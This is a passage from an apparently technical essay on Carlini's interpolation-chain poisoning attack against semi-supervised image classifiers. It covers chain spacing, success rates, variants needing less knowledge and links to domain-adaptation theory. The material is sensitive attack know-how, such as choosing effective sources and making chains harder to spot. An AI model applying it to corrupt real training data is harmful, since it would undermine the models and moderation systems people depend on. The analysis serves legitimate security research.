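| 4 | 4 becomes A | Spreading stops. 5 and 6 become A; 7 and **the target become B** | 4 becomes A; 7 becomes B |
| 5 | 5 becomes A | | 5 becomes A; 6 becomes B |
| 6 | 6 becomes A | | |
| 7 | 7 becomes A | | |
| 8 | **Target becomes A** | | |

The full chain succeeds even though the target is four times as far from the labelled A as from the labelled B, because every gap on A's side is small enough for A's label to cross. The gap between 9.5 and 8 is too wide for B's label.

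One missing point is enough to stop the attack. Carlini found that in real chains the label also sometimes stopped partway, in some cases as far along as α = 0.9, and that the model's labels no longer changed after a certain time in training. He does not know why. In the example, the stuck chain ends up with two labels, and the points near the target support the target's true class.

The last column shows the effect of a genuine neighbour. The point at 8.8 lets B's label reach the target in round 3, five rounds before A's could arrive. B's label then spreads back along the attacker's chain and meets A's between 5 and 6. More chain points would not help here, because no label can move farther than 1 in a round. The attacker would need a source closer to the target, or a target with fewer genuine pictures around it. This may partly explain why some images in Carlini's experiments were much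 harder to poison than others, although he found no explanation.

The example leaves out some important features of real training. Its labels are permanent, whereas the labels a neural network predicts can change at every update. A network also learns its own measure of similarity between pictures, which need not agree with pixel distance. The example's reach is fixed at 1, but several chain images close together train a network more often in that region and may extend the reach.

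### How to space the images

The attacker has to decide how many images to put in each part of the chain. Carlini describes this choice with a density function ρ. The source and target copies stay fixed at 0 and 1, and the attacker draws the other blend weights at random, with

$$\Pr[p<\alpha<q] = \frac{\int_p^q \rho(x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 \rho(x)\,dx}$$

A constant ρ spreads the images evenly on average. Carlini's preferred function is ρ(x) = 1.5 − x, which makes the chain three times as dense at the source as at the target. This function integrates to 1 from 0 to 1, so on average the first tenth of the chain holds 14.5% of the images and the last tenth holds 5.5%. A poisoning rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 allows 50 images, so about 7 fall in the first tenth and 3 in the last.

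Carlini compared eleven density functions by attacking FixMatch trained on 40 labelled images. He tested each function eight times at each poisoning rate, using the same randomly chosen pairs of images for every function. The table gives the results for nine of them, with the expected number of images at either end of a 50-image chain.

| Density function | Expected in first tenth | Expected in last tenth | Successes at 0.1% | Successes at 0.2% | Successes at 0.5% |
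|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − x)² | 13.6 | 0.05 | 0/8 | 3/8 | 7/8 |
| x | 0.5 | 9.5 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 6/8 |
| x⁴ + (1 − x)⁴ | 10.2 | 10.2 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |
| √(1 − x) | 7.3 | 1.6 | 3/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 |
| x² + (1 − x)² | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4/8 | 6/8 | 8/8 |
| (1 − x)² + 0.5 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| 1 − x | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| 1.5 − x | 7.3 | 2.8 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |

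The other two functions use the symbol φ, which Carlini does not define. In eight attempts at each rate, one function succeeded once at the lowest rate and seven times at the highest, and the other succeeded twice and eight times.

The function (1 − x)² fails near the target. Carlini reports that the label reaches about α = 0.9 but the target keeps its true class, because too few images lie near it for consistency training to work. The size of the gap between the last blend and the target supports this explanation. With 50 random draws from this density, the last blend typically lies at about 0.76, which leaves a gap of 0.24. The typical gap falls to 0.19 with 100 draws and 0.14 with 250, while the number of successful attacks rises from none to three to seven. Under 1 − x, the typical gap is 0.12 with 50 images and 0.08 with 100, and the attack succeeds five and eight times, respectively.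 In both cases, adding images also brings the last one closer to the target, so these results do not distinguish between the two effects.

The function x is the mirror image of 1 − x, and when it fails, it usually does so near the source. In Carlini's runs, whenever the label got past α = 0.25, it reached the target. Over the three poisoning rates, x succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts and 1 − x in 21, so having few images near the source seems to do more harm than having few near the target. This is possibly because x places many images that look like the target close to it. If the model guesses the target's true class for these images, they reinforce that guess before the attacker's label arrives.

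A density also has to put enough images near the middle of the range. The function x⁴ + (1 − x)⁴ puts about 20 of 50 images in the two outer tenths but only 3 or 4 between α = 0.4 and 0.6, where a uniform density would put 10. Drawing at random adds further gaps, and the largest gap among 50 uniform draws averages about 0.09, more than four times the gap between evenly spaced images.

Eight attempts are too few to rank the functions precisely. The difference between 0 and 7 successes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that between 4 and 7 could well be. The functions √(1 − x) and 1.5 − x put similar numbers of images at the source's end and differ by about one image at the target's end, yet at the lowest rate the first succeeded three times and the second seven. Picking the best of eleven functions after so few attempts probably also exaggerates its advantage. At a rate of 0.5%, every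 function succeeded at least six times, so careful spacing matters mainly when the attacker can add few images.

Carlini also tried several ways to calculate the best spacing. He trained classifiers repeatedly and used a binary search to find where the chain needed another image. He started with a dense chain of 500 images and removed some for as long as the attack succeeded. He also measured how far away from one image training could still raise the model's confidence. All three methods failed because the value of an image depends on which others are present. In the one-dimensional example, the point at 4 is essential if its neighbours are at 3 and 5, but useless if there are also points at 3.5 and 4.5. Removing images one at a time tended to leave more images than a uniform chain would need.

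Carlini found that, for a fixed number of images, a single chain always did better than several chains from different sources to the same target, even though one of several could succeed if another broke. Parallel chains help in label propagation, but thresholded labels do not weaken along the chain, so it makes sense that placing images closer together helps more than adding chains.

Adding a little random noise to the blends did not help either, and adding more made the attack worse. Carlini tried noise because pixels take whole-number values, so two very close blends can round to the same picture. Such duplicates were useful, since the model trains twice as often on an image inserted twice.

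### A recorded training run

If this account of the attack is right, the model's confidence in the attacker's label should rise during training for each chain image, starting with the source and ending with the target. To check this, Carlini saved the model's predictions for every chain image after each epoch of a FixMatch run.

At the start, the model gave each chain image a probability of about 10% for the attacker's label, which is chance level for ten classes. After about 10 epochs, it classified the source correctly. It then assigned the attacker's label to images farther along the chain, including the one at α = 0.25. Near epoch 80 it began to assign the label to the target, and by the end of training it did so for every chain image.

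The label thus took about 70 epochs to travel from the source to the target. This is good evidence for the proposed order, because if the model were only uncertain about the target, we would not expect its predictions to change one after another along the chain. However, this is one successful run, and a run in which the label stopped partway might have shown more about what stops it.

### The same process as a useful method

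Researchers in gradual domain adaptation study a similar process because they want labels to spread. A domain is a body of data with its own typical appearance, such as photographs from one period. A classifier trained on photographs from one period may do badly on those from a later one, but unlabelled photographs from the years between can help it adjust. In gradual self-training, the model labels the next domain, trains on those labels and moves on to the one after it.

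In gradual self-training, the data change in appearance but keep their true class, so the label that reaches the end is correct, whereas in a poisoning chain the true class changes and that label is wrong. The intermediate data are unlabelled in both cases, so pseudo-labelling alone cannot distinguish the two. The conditions under which gradual self-training succeeds are therefore also clues to when a poisoning chain will succeed.

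Kumar and colleagues proved the first guarantee for gradual self-training, using linear classifiers. Their training method tries to keep every point at least a margin of 1/R from the boundary, where R limits the size of the classifier's weights. If every point moves by less than the margin, points that had the full margin stay on the correct side and receive correct labels. Training on those labels gives a new classifier with the margin restored, and the next small step can follow. Their bound for one step is

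$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

L is a loss between 0 and 1 that penalises points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Here ρ is the farthest any point has to move between the two domains (not a density function), and α\* is the loss of the best possible classifier on the new domain (not a blend weight). B limits the typical size of the data, n is the number of unlabelled examples in the step, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

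The bound multiplies the previous step's loss by 4 when points move by half the margin, and by 20 when they move by 90% of it. Even for very small steps the multiplier is 2, so ten steps can multiply the initial loss by about 1,000. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially. But the error stays at zero over any number of steps if a perfect classifier exists at every step, the initial classifier makes no errors and unlabelled data are unlimited. *ADAPT* (2025) applies the bound to malware detection. Malware changes more than harmless software does, so its multiplier is larger and its guarantee weaker.

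In a chain, the size of each step matters more than the distance between the ends. This agrees with the one-dimensional example and with the failures of (1 − x)². *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) likewise concludes that gradual self-training is unsuitable when neighbouring domains are far apart.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The labelled images were rotated by up to 5 degrees, the final ones by 55 to 60 degrees, and the unlabelled ones by the angles between. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not learn from the same image at successive angles.

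| Method | Accuracy on the final digits |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% |
| Self-training directly on the final digits | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled digits in one pool | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training, in order of angle | 87.9% |
| Gradual self-training, with a growing share of final digits and no angles between | 33.5% |

The last row corresponds to a chain with its middle missing. The mixture changed gradually from one domain to the next, but no digit had an intermediate angle, and the result was hardly better than going directly to the final digits.

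The pooled result seems to conflict with how a poisoning chain works, since the label spreads along the chain even though the attacker's images also go into one pool in no particular order. The confidence threshold probably explains the difference. Kumar and colleagues discarded only the least confident 10% of images and trained on all the others at once, so most of the steeply rotated digits received early and often wrong labels. FixMatch's built-in curriculum instead admits a chain's images roughly in order from the source outwards. Kumar and colleagues did not test FixMatch, so their experiment does not confirm this explanation.

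Gradual self-training worked better with hard labels, which put all the probability on one class, as FixMatch's pseudo-labels do. In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, it reached 83.8% accuracy with hard labels and 44.1% with soft ones. The advantage was much smaller on a set of school portraits from different years, at 82.6% against 80.1%. Regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, mattered about as much. Without it, accuracy on the digits was 45.8%, because training a model on labels it already agrees with changes it little.

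Later work supports the preference for hard labels. *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (2024) compares them with soft labels at five settings, from sharpened to flattened, and the hard ones do better. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyse a model that predicts a number instead of a class and repeatedly trains on its own unrounded predictions. Each round removes some random error but also shrinks what the model correctly learned. In their simplest case, the surviving share of the signal after k fits is

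$$\left(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\right)^k$$

where s is the strength of the main pattern in the data and τ is the number of features per example, minus 1. With s = 25 and two features per example, about 14% survives after 50 fits. Test error first falls and then rises, so there is a best time to stop. Rounding to a class label would interrupt this decay, but their model has no classes and therefore no such step.

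### Path length and the straight line

Kumar and colleagues' bound grows so quickly that it soon promises nothing, although experiments often improve with a moderate number of steps. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced it with one that grows only in proportion to the number of steps T:

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

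Here ε₀ and ε_T are the errors on the first and last domains, Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains, and n is the number of examples in each. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. The product TΔ is the total length of the path. On four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that adding steps reduced the final error up to a point and then increased it.

The new bound is not better in every case. It grows with the length of the whole path even if no step exceeds the margin, whereas Kumar and colleagues' argument allows a perfect classifier to shift any distance without error. A poisoning chain with small steps is closer to the case Kumar and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues also assume many examples per step, but a chain has about one. With n = 1, the term T/√n becomes T, so the bound gives no useful limit on the error.

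Path length helps explain why simple blending is a sensible choice. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves that the total length is smallest when the intermediate domains lie in order on the shortest path between the first and the last. For two single images and ordinary pixel distance, that path is the straight line that Carlini's formula follows. The size of the gaps between images can explain why some densities work better than others, but path length cannot, because the density function moves images along the line without changing its length.

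Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the separate steps of gradual self-training with a continuous movement that a network learns. They report 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits, against 83.8% for gradual self-training, and 99.2% against 74.0% on digits with shifting colours. Their method needs to know the order of the domains and uses a fixed classifier trained on the labelled data to keep the classes apart. FixMatch has neither the order nor such a classifier, so these gains do not show that FixMatch could carry a label along a chain more reliably.

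### Why good average accuracy does not protect the target

Another group of results explains why self-training often corrects wrong guesses instead of spreading them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, treat two examples as neighbours if small alterations can turn both into the same input. Their main assumption, expansion, says that any small group V within a class has a neighbourhood N(V) larger than itself by some factor c > 1:

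$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

P_i is the share of class i that a set contains. If V consists of wrongly labelled examples, its neighbourhood must also contain many correctly labelled ones, and consistency training lets those correct the mistakes. The authors also assume separation, which means that few examples have an altered version in another class. Let μ be an upper limit on the share that do. When c is above 3 and the initial guesses are wrong for less than a third of every class, the best classifier under their training objective satisfies

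$$\text{Err}(\text{new}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(\text{guesses}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

With c = 6 and wrong guesses for 10% of the examples, the new error is at most 4% plus 2.4μ.

A chain violates separation because its small steps lead from one class into another, but it does so for very few examples. If the poisoned CIFAR-10 set were the entire population and all 50 chain images counted towards μ, they would add about 0.1 percentage points to μ and 0.24 points to the limit on the error. The guarantee would remain almost as good, but the model could still misclassify the target, because the guarantee limits the average error and the attacker needs only one mistake. This fits Carlini's finding that the poisoned models kept their normal accuracy.

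Wei and colleagues also point out that expansion is an assumption about all possible images of a class, not about the training set. Images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. In a set of 100,000 generated pictures, the nearest neighbours of misclassified pictures were much farther away than those found by searching everything the generator could produce. An attacker, however, can place the images in a chain as close together as the budget allows. A genuine picture near the target, like the point at 8.8, could protect it, but such close neighbours may be rare.

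Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, extend the theory to groups that the labelled data do not cover, such as a new breed of dog. They prove that labels can spread from a familiar group to a new one even if the starting classifier gets every example of the new group wrong:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \max\!\left(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\right)\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}$$

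In this bound, r limits how much more common a group can be in the new data than in the old, and γ is the margin by which the starting classifier favours the right class on the familiar groups. The bound does not depend on the starting classifier's accuracy on the new groups. In an experiment with such shifts, FixMatch did over 8% better than methods that try to make the model represent the old and new data similarly.

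The proof requires each connected pair of groups to have a single true class, but a chain connects examples of two classes. In the one-dimensional example, consistency training would penalise each pair of points within distance 1 that have different labels. With the full chain, the true labels create at least one such pair, because the class changes from A to B somewhere between 0 and 8. Labelling every point from 0 to 8 as A creates none, since the gap between 8 and 9.5 is too wide to count. The wrong labelling therefore satisfies the training objective better than the true one. Adding the genuine point at 8.8 closes the gap, so every labelling that matches the two labelled points has at least one inconsistent pair, and the outcome depends on which label reaches the target first.

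## 2021: success rates, and attacks with less knowledge

In theory, a label can spread along a chain into the wrong class. Carlini measured how often this happens in practice, using models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. For each combination of method, dataset, poisoning rate and number of labels, he made eight attempts, each with a new random source image and target image. He took the targets from the test images and picked a random wrong class as the label the attacker wanted. An attempt succeeded only if the trained model gave the target that exact label.

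Chance misclassifications hardly affect these counts. With 40 labels, FixMatch misclassifies about 11% of CIFAR-10 test images. If these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a random target would get the attacker's label by chance about 1.3% of the time.

There were only eight attempts because training was slow. One FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10. All the models in the main experiments used the same small network with 1.4 million weights, which reaches 96.38% accuracy when trained with every label. Carlini checked in each experiment that the poisoned models kept their normal accuracy.

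### Results by method, dataset and poisoning rate

The table gives the number of successes in eight attempts. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN models had 40 labelled images and the STL-10 models had 1,000. Carlini did not test UDA on STL-10 because UDA's developers had not shown that it works on that dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% / 0.2% / 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% / 0.2% / 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% / 0.2% / 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
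| MixMatch | 5 / 6 / 8 | 4 / 5 / 5 | 4 / 6 / 7 |
| UDA | 5 / 7 / 8 | 5 / 5 / 6 | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7 / 8 / 8 | 7 / 7 / 8 | 6 / 8 / 8 |

Across all methods and datasets, the attack succeeded in 43 of 64 attempts (67%) at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 52 (81%) at 0.2% and 58 (91%) at 0.5%. FixMatch was the easiest to poison. At 0.1%, it gave the target the attacker's label in 20 of 24 attempts, compared with 13 of 24 for MixMatch.

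These results also suggest that the number of poisoned images does not by itself determine how often the attack succeeds, and that their share of the dataset may matter more. At a rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded in 17 of 24 attempts on CIFAR-10 with 50 images, and in 16 of 24 on SVHN with about 600. At 0.5%, it succeeded in all 24 attempts on CIFAR-10 with 250 images, but in only 19 on SVHN with about 3,000.

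The share plausibly matters because each training step uses a fixed number of images. FixMatch's standard settings use 448 unlabelled images per step, so at a rate of 0.1% a chain image comes up about once every two steps, whatever the size of the dataset. The comparison is indirect, because house numbers and photographs of animals may differ in how easily a label spreads from image to image. But it doesn't support the idea that 50 images would be enough in a collection of hundreds of millions.

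### How little eight attempts can settle

Seven successes in eight looks like a rate of 88%, but a wide range of true rates could produce it. The usual 95% interval leaves out a rate p if it is so low that seven or more successes would have a chance below 2.5%, or so high that seven or fewer would. The lower limit solves

$$8p^7(1-p) + p^8 = 0.025$$

which gives p ≈ 0.47. The upper limit solves $1 - p^8 = 0.025$, which gives p ≈ 0.997. So 7 of 8 is compatible with an attack that works slightly less than half of the time and with one that almost never fails. The interval for 4 of 8 runs from 16% to 84%, and even 8 of 8 only shows that the true rate is probably above 63%.

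Two of Carlini's experiments included the same setting, MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but had different results. The attack succeeded in 4 of 8 attempts in the experiment on poisoning rates and in 6 of 8 in the experiment on numbers of labels. Chance alone could explain the difference. If the true success rate were 5 in 8, two independent sets of eight attempts would differ by at least two successes about 44% of the time.

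Carlini used the same random images throughout each table, so no method could do better than another merely because it was tested on easier images. This makes comparisons within a table more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. The pooled figures are less reliable than their intervals suggest, because many runs share images. The 67% comes from 64 training runs but at most 24 different image pairs, eight per dataset. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of roughly 55% to 77%, and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

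The rise in success rate from 67% to 91% is more certain than any single entry, because the attack did at least as well at 0.5% as at 0.1% in all eight combinations of method and dataset. It is also clear that a chain making up 0.1% of the unlabelled data can poison all three methods, but its exact success rate against any one of them is uncertain.

### Some images are much harder than others

To find out how much the attack's success depends on the choice of images, Carlini trained FixMatch another 1,600 times on CIFAR-10, once for every pairing of 40 source images with 40 target images. Each group had four images from every class. Full runs would have taken about 32,000 processor-hours, so he removed half the unlabelled images and trained for a quarter of the usual epochs. The poisoning rate stayed at 0.1%, which now meant 25 chain images.

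The attack succeeded in 51% of these runs. Carlini attributes the lower rate to the reduced training, which is reasonable because the label took about 70 epochs to reach the target in the run he recorded. A full grid of this kind contains 160 pairs whose source and target share a class, so a "success" is just a correct classification. Carlini does not say whether he counted them. If he did, and all 160 were classified correctly, the rate for genuine attacks would be about 46%.

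The success rate varied greatly with the attacker's label but little with the target's true class. Attempts to turn the target into a bird or a cat succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 25% for a horse. The low rate for horses may be due to poor source images rather than the class itself, since the attacker's label is always the class of the source image and all the horse attempts started from the same four pictures.

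Individual images differed even more. Some targets hardly ever took the attacker's label from any source, and others took it from nearly all of them. Some sources worked against almost any target, while others seldom worked. Chance alone would not produce such extremes. If every pair had the same 51% chance of success, about 95% of the images would have between 14 and 27 successes in their 40 runs. Carlini tried several times to explain the differences but could not.

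An attacker can exploit the differences between sources but not those between targets, because the target is usually fixed by what the attacker wants, while any known labelled image of the right class can serve as the source. Carlini found no way to recognise a good source except to train models and see. Testing 40 candidates with full FixMatch runs would take 800 processor-hours, which is a lot of computation but possible, and the attacker would need data similar to the victim's. His main experiments used random sources, so they may understate what a patient attacker could do.

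### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini's most far-reaching claim is that more accurate training methods are also more vulnerable, and that progress in semi-supervised learning will therefore make poisoning worse. He compared seven methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, training ten models for each point.

Besides FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, he tested four older methods:

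- Pseudo-Labels is Lee's method from 2013.
- Virtual Adversarial Training (VAT) looks for the small change to each image that would most alter the prediction, and trains the model to resist it.
- Mean Teacher takes its guesses from an average of the model's earlier weights instead of its current ones.
- Pi Model asks for the same answer when random parts of the network are switched off.

The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three recent methods. It rarely succeeded against the older four, whose accuracy was roughly 60% at best, and never against Mean Teacher.

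The recent methods differ from the older ones in much more than accuracy, so Carlini also trained weaker versions of FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. He used a slightly smaller network and fewer training steps, which reduced their accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The attack succeeded less often against these versions, and Carlini saw a clear relationship between accuracy and vulnerability. He hypothesizes that better methods extract more meaning from the unlabelled images, including the attacker's.

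The weakened models are a sensible control, but they leave two gaps. First, stopping training early also gives the label less time to spread along the chain, so a chain that needs 80 epochs will fail in a shorter run even if accuracy has no effect on the attack. Second, the weakened models were still more accurate than the older methods, so the experiment never compares old and new methods at the same accuracy.

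Carlini raises another possible bias. He developed the attack mainly against recent methods and may have tuned it to them without meaning to. He thinks this unlikely because the attack is so simple. That is a fair answer for the blending, but he chose the density function by testing eleven on FixMatch, so a different spacing might suit MixMatch or Mean Teacher better.

Among the three recent methods, the more accurate ones were also more vulnerable on CIFAR-10. Over the three poisoning rates, the attack succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts against MixMatch, 20 against UDA and 23 against FixMatch, and error rates in the comparison by Sohn and colleagues decrease in the same order. On SVHN with 40 labels, FixMatch is again both the most accurate and the most vulnerable of the three. But Sohn and colleagues found UDA less accurate than MixMatch in that setting, and the attack still succeeded slightly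 more often against UDA. Carlini compares only FixMatch and MixMatch on SVHN, and cites 20 successes in 24 attempts against FixMatch and 15 against MixMatch. Those totals match his experiment that varied the number of labels. His experiment on poisoning rates gives 22 and 14, so FixMatch is more vulnerable in both.

FixMatch's greater vulnerability could also come from its hard labels. Once a guess passes the confidence threshold, FixMatch trains on it as a full-strength label, and this happens at every link of the chain. If that explains the difference, the vulnerability comes from a particular design, and a future method could be accurate without it.

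Limited evidence from other attacks mostly agrees with Carlini's. *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023) describes a backdoor attack through unlabelled images that worked best on FixMatch and worst on VAT. In *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) based their attack on Carlini's but designed it for federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and a server combines the results. Their poisoned images are noisy copies instead of blends. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded 66% of the time with FixMatch and 62% with MixMatch on MNIST digits, and 58% and 57% on CIFAR-10. At 0.2% on CIFAR-10, it succeeded more often with MixMatch (62%) than with FixMatch (59%).

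Liu and colleagues guess from this that more advanced methods are more vulnerable because they depend more on the quality of their pseudo-labels. The differences are only a few points, and some are in the wrong direction, so they don't support that conclusion. Liu and colleagues also attribute MixMatch's slight advantage to its strong alterations of the images, but FixMatch is the method that uses strong alterations.

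One comparison suggests that attack success is not simply linked to accuracy. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) planted backdoors in FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and found them less effective when the attacker's class was number 2 or 3, where the model's accuracy was only 72% and 65%. They relate this to Carlini's finding. But in the dataset's standard numbering, classes 2 and 3 are birds and cats, which were among the easiest labels to reach with a chain. A class that the model learns badly may therefore be a good choice for a chain even if it is a poor one for a backdoor. This is only a possibility, because Carlini's bird and cat results come from just four source images each.

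### More labelled examples

More labels also make a model more accurate, but in this case the risk tends to go down. Carlini repeated the attack at a poisoning rate of 0.1% with different numbers of labelled images, again making eight attempts for each number.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40 / 250 / 4,000 labels | SVHN, 40 / 250 / 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 / 4 / 1 | 6 / 4 / 5 |
| UDA | 5 / 5 / 2 | 5 / 4 / 4 |
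| FixMatch | 7 / 7 / 7 | 7 / 6 / 7 |

Carlini's explanation is that a model with more labels has to infer less. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where 4,000 labels reduced the successes to one for MixMatch and two for UDA. More labelled images also make the target more likely to have a correctly labelled neighbour, whose label can reach it before the attacker's label arrives along the chain.

On SVHN the effect is slight or absent. Four thousand labels are 8% of CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of SVHN, which may be why they helped less there. For FixMatch, a hundred times as many labels made no difference on either dataset. With eight attempts, a moderate fall in the attack's success rate could go unnoticed, but one as large as MixMatch's on CIFAR-10 would probably have shown up. A builder who uses FixMatch therefore cannot rely on labelling a few thousand images to protect against the attack.

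Adding labels makes a model more accurate, but the table shows that it does not increase the risk. Carlini therefore claims that more accurate training methods are more vulnerable only when the methods are compared on equal data. How much a method relies on its own guesses explains both findings better than accuracy does.

### Attacking without a known labelled example

The basic attack requires the attacker to know one image in the labelled set. Carlini first tried to remove this requirement by starting the chain at an arbitrary image of the attacker's chosen class from outside the labelled set. In every trial, the model gave both ends of the chain the same label, but this label was rarely the attacker's chosen class, and most often it was neither that class nor the target's true class.

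The reason is that no image in such a chain has a known label to spread. During training, some blend in the middle happens to pass the confidence threshold first, and its guessed label spreads in both directions. For instance, the model might label a blend of a horse and a truck as a deer, and would then label both the horse and the truck as deer.

Carlini's remedy was to have the attacker connect additional pictures of the desired class to the source, each through its own chain of blends. The model is then more likely to label the source correctly before a wrong label takes over. This takes more images, so Carlini tested it at higher poisoning rates. The table shows the number of successes in eight attempts.

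| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5% / 1% | SVHN, 0.5% / 1% |
|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 2 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| UDA | 2 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| FixMatch | 3 / 4 | 3 / 5 |

Of 48 attempts at each level, 17 succeeded at 0.5% and 24 at 1%. An attacker who knows a labelled example does better with a tenth as many images. FixMatch also loses most of its extra vulnerability here. Perhaps its main weakness is that it passes on labels so reliably, which helps the attacker only if the right label gets into the chain.

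However, even without any knowledge of the training data, every one of these attempts made the model misclassify the target, though not always with the attacker's label. That may be enough for someone who only wants a moderation system to miss a banned image.

This perfect record is surprising. If any blend can pass the threshold first, one close to the target should sometimes do so with the target's true class, which would protect the target. Carlini's explanation of the stray labels does not show why this never happened. The experiment would be worth repeating with more targets, particularly typical ones that a model learns early.

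### Paths made by an image generator

A half-and-half blend of a bird and a dog looks like a double exposure, and a person glancing through the data could remove it. Carlini also built a chain with a generative adversarial network (GAN), since the attack does not depend on blending pixels. The generator G of a GAN turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic picture. Small changes to the vector produce small changes in the content of the picture, such as which way a face is turned.

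The attacker looks for a latent vector z′ whose picture resembles the source and a vector z\* whose picture resembles the target, and blends the vectors instead of the pixels:

$$x_\alpha = G\big((1-\alpha)\,z' + \alpha\,z^*\big)$$

The generator usually cannot reproduce a given photograph exactly, so the attacker adds a short pixel blend at each end of the chain, from the real source to G(z′) and from G(z\*) to the real target. Most of the chain is then generated pictures, and each blend joins two images that already look alike.

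With a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. Carlini considers this a slight reduction and attributes it to the less direct path. But this result is compatible with any true rate from 56% to 99.7%, so there may be no reduction. More importantly, he did not test this version at 0.1%, where the basic attack already works well. A longer path needs more images to keep the steps small, and the experiment does not show how many.

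### Starting from a known pretrained model

Many builders start from the weights of an existing model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. If those weights are public, the attacker can work out in advance how the model will label any picture. There is then no need for a labelled example or for the slow first stage in which the model learns the source. The attacker searches for the smallest change δ that makes the starting model give the target the wrong label:

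$$x' = x^* + \delta, \qquad \delta = \arg\min_{\delta}\,\lVert\delta\rVert \;\;\text{such that}\;\; f_{\text{init}}(x^*+\delta) = y^*$$

This is an adversarial example, and it becomes the source of the chain. It lies very close to the target, so the label only has to spread a short distance.

In one experiment, Carlini trained a semi-supervised model on half of the unlabelled images and gave its weights to the attacker. He then continued training on the other half, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The model very quickly gave the target the attacker's label, and 8 of 10 trials succeeded. Carlini calls this attack even more effective than the basic one. It was faster, but its success rate was no higher than the 7 of 8 he reports for FixMatch at the same poisoning rate.

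The poisoned images look different in this variant because the source is the target with a barely visible alteration. To a person, the chain would probably look like repeated copies of one picture with its true content. In most trials, the random flips and distortions in training evidently did not cancel this small change, though they might have been expected to.

In Carlini's experiment, the attacker knew the exact weights of the starting model, which had been trained on the same kind of images as the final model. An attacker also knows the starting weights when someone fine-tunes a public model such as DINOv2 on their own photographs, but that person must first add a new classification layer. The attacker cannot know that layer, and the starting model cannot assign labels without it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about today's pretrained vision models than it might seem.

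### Extensions that did not help

Computing the best spacing, adding noise and using several chains to one target all failed to improve the basic attack. In the attack without a labelled example, extra chains between the source and other pictures of its class did help, because they supply a label that the source lacks. When the source is already labelled, the attacker does better to use every image on the path to the target.

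Carlini also let the attacker add one correctly labelled image of their own design to the labelled set. He tried images unlike anything in the dataset, and a known attack on supervised learning that subtly alters a correctly labelled image. Neither worked better than choosing a good source from the existing labelled images, so for this attack, access to the labelled set helps the attacker little beyond showing them what is in it.

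Duplicate images helped the backdoor attack of Shejwalkar and colleagues, as they had helped Carlini's chain. Replacing some of the poisoned images with copies of others, without raising the total, increased the attack success rate from 81.5% to 84.3% with UDA on CIFAR-10. But the benefit depended heavily on the number of copies, and Shejwalkar and colleagues did not think that number was worth tuning.

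It is still unexplained why some chains stall partway, but the attempts without a labelled source offer a hint. When neither end of the chain had a label, both ends always finished with the same label. Stalls, where the two ends have different labels, appeared when the source was a labelled image. This would fit the one-dimensional example, in which a stuck chain ends up with a different label at each end. Carlini did not test this, but recording which label the far part of a stalled chain takes, and when, would be an easy way to check.

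### Tests on later methods

Carlini's experiments date from 2021, and many newer methods have since followed the ones he attacked. A search found no published tests of the chain on FlexMatch, FreeMatch or pretrained vision models, and no independent replication of his original success rates. The closest follow-up appears to be *A Manifold Consistency Interpolation Method of Poisoning Attacks Against Semi-Supervised Model* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which, judging by its title, describes another attack based on interpolation.

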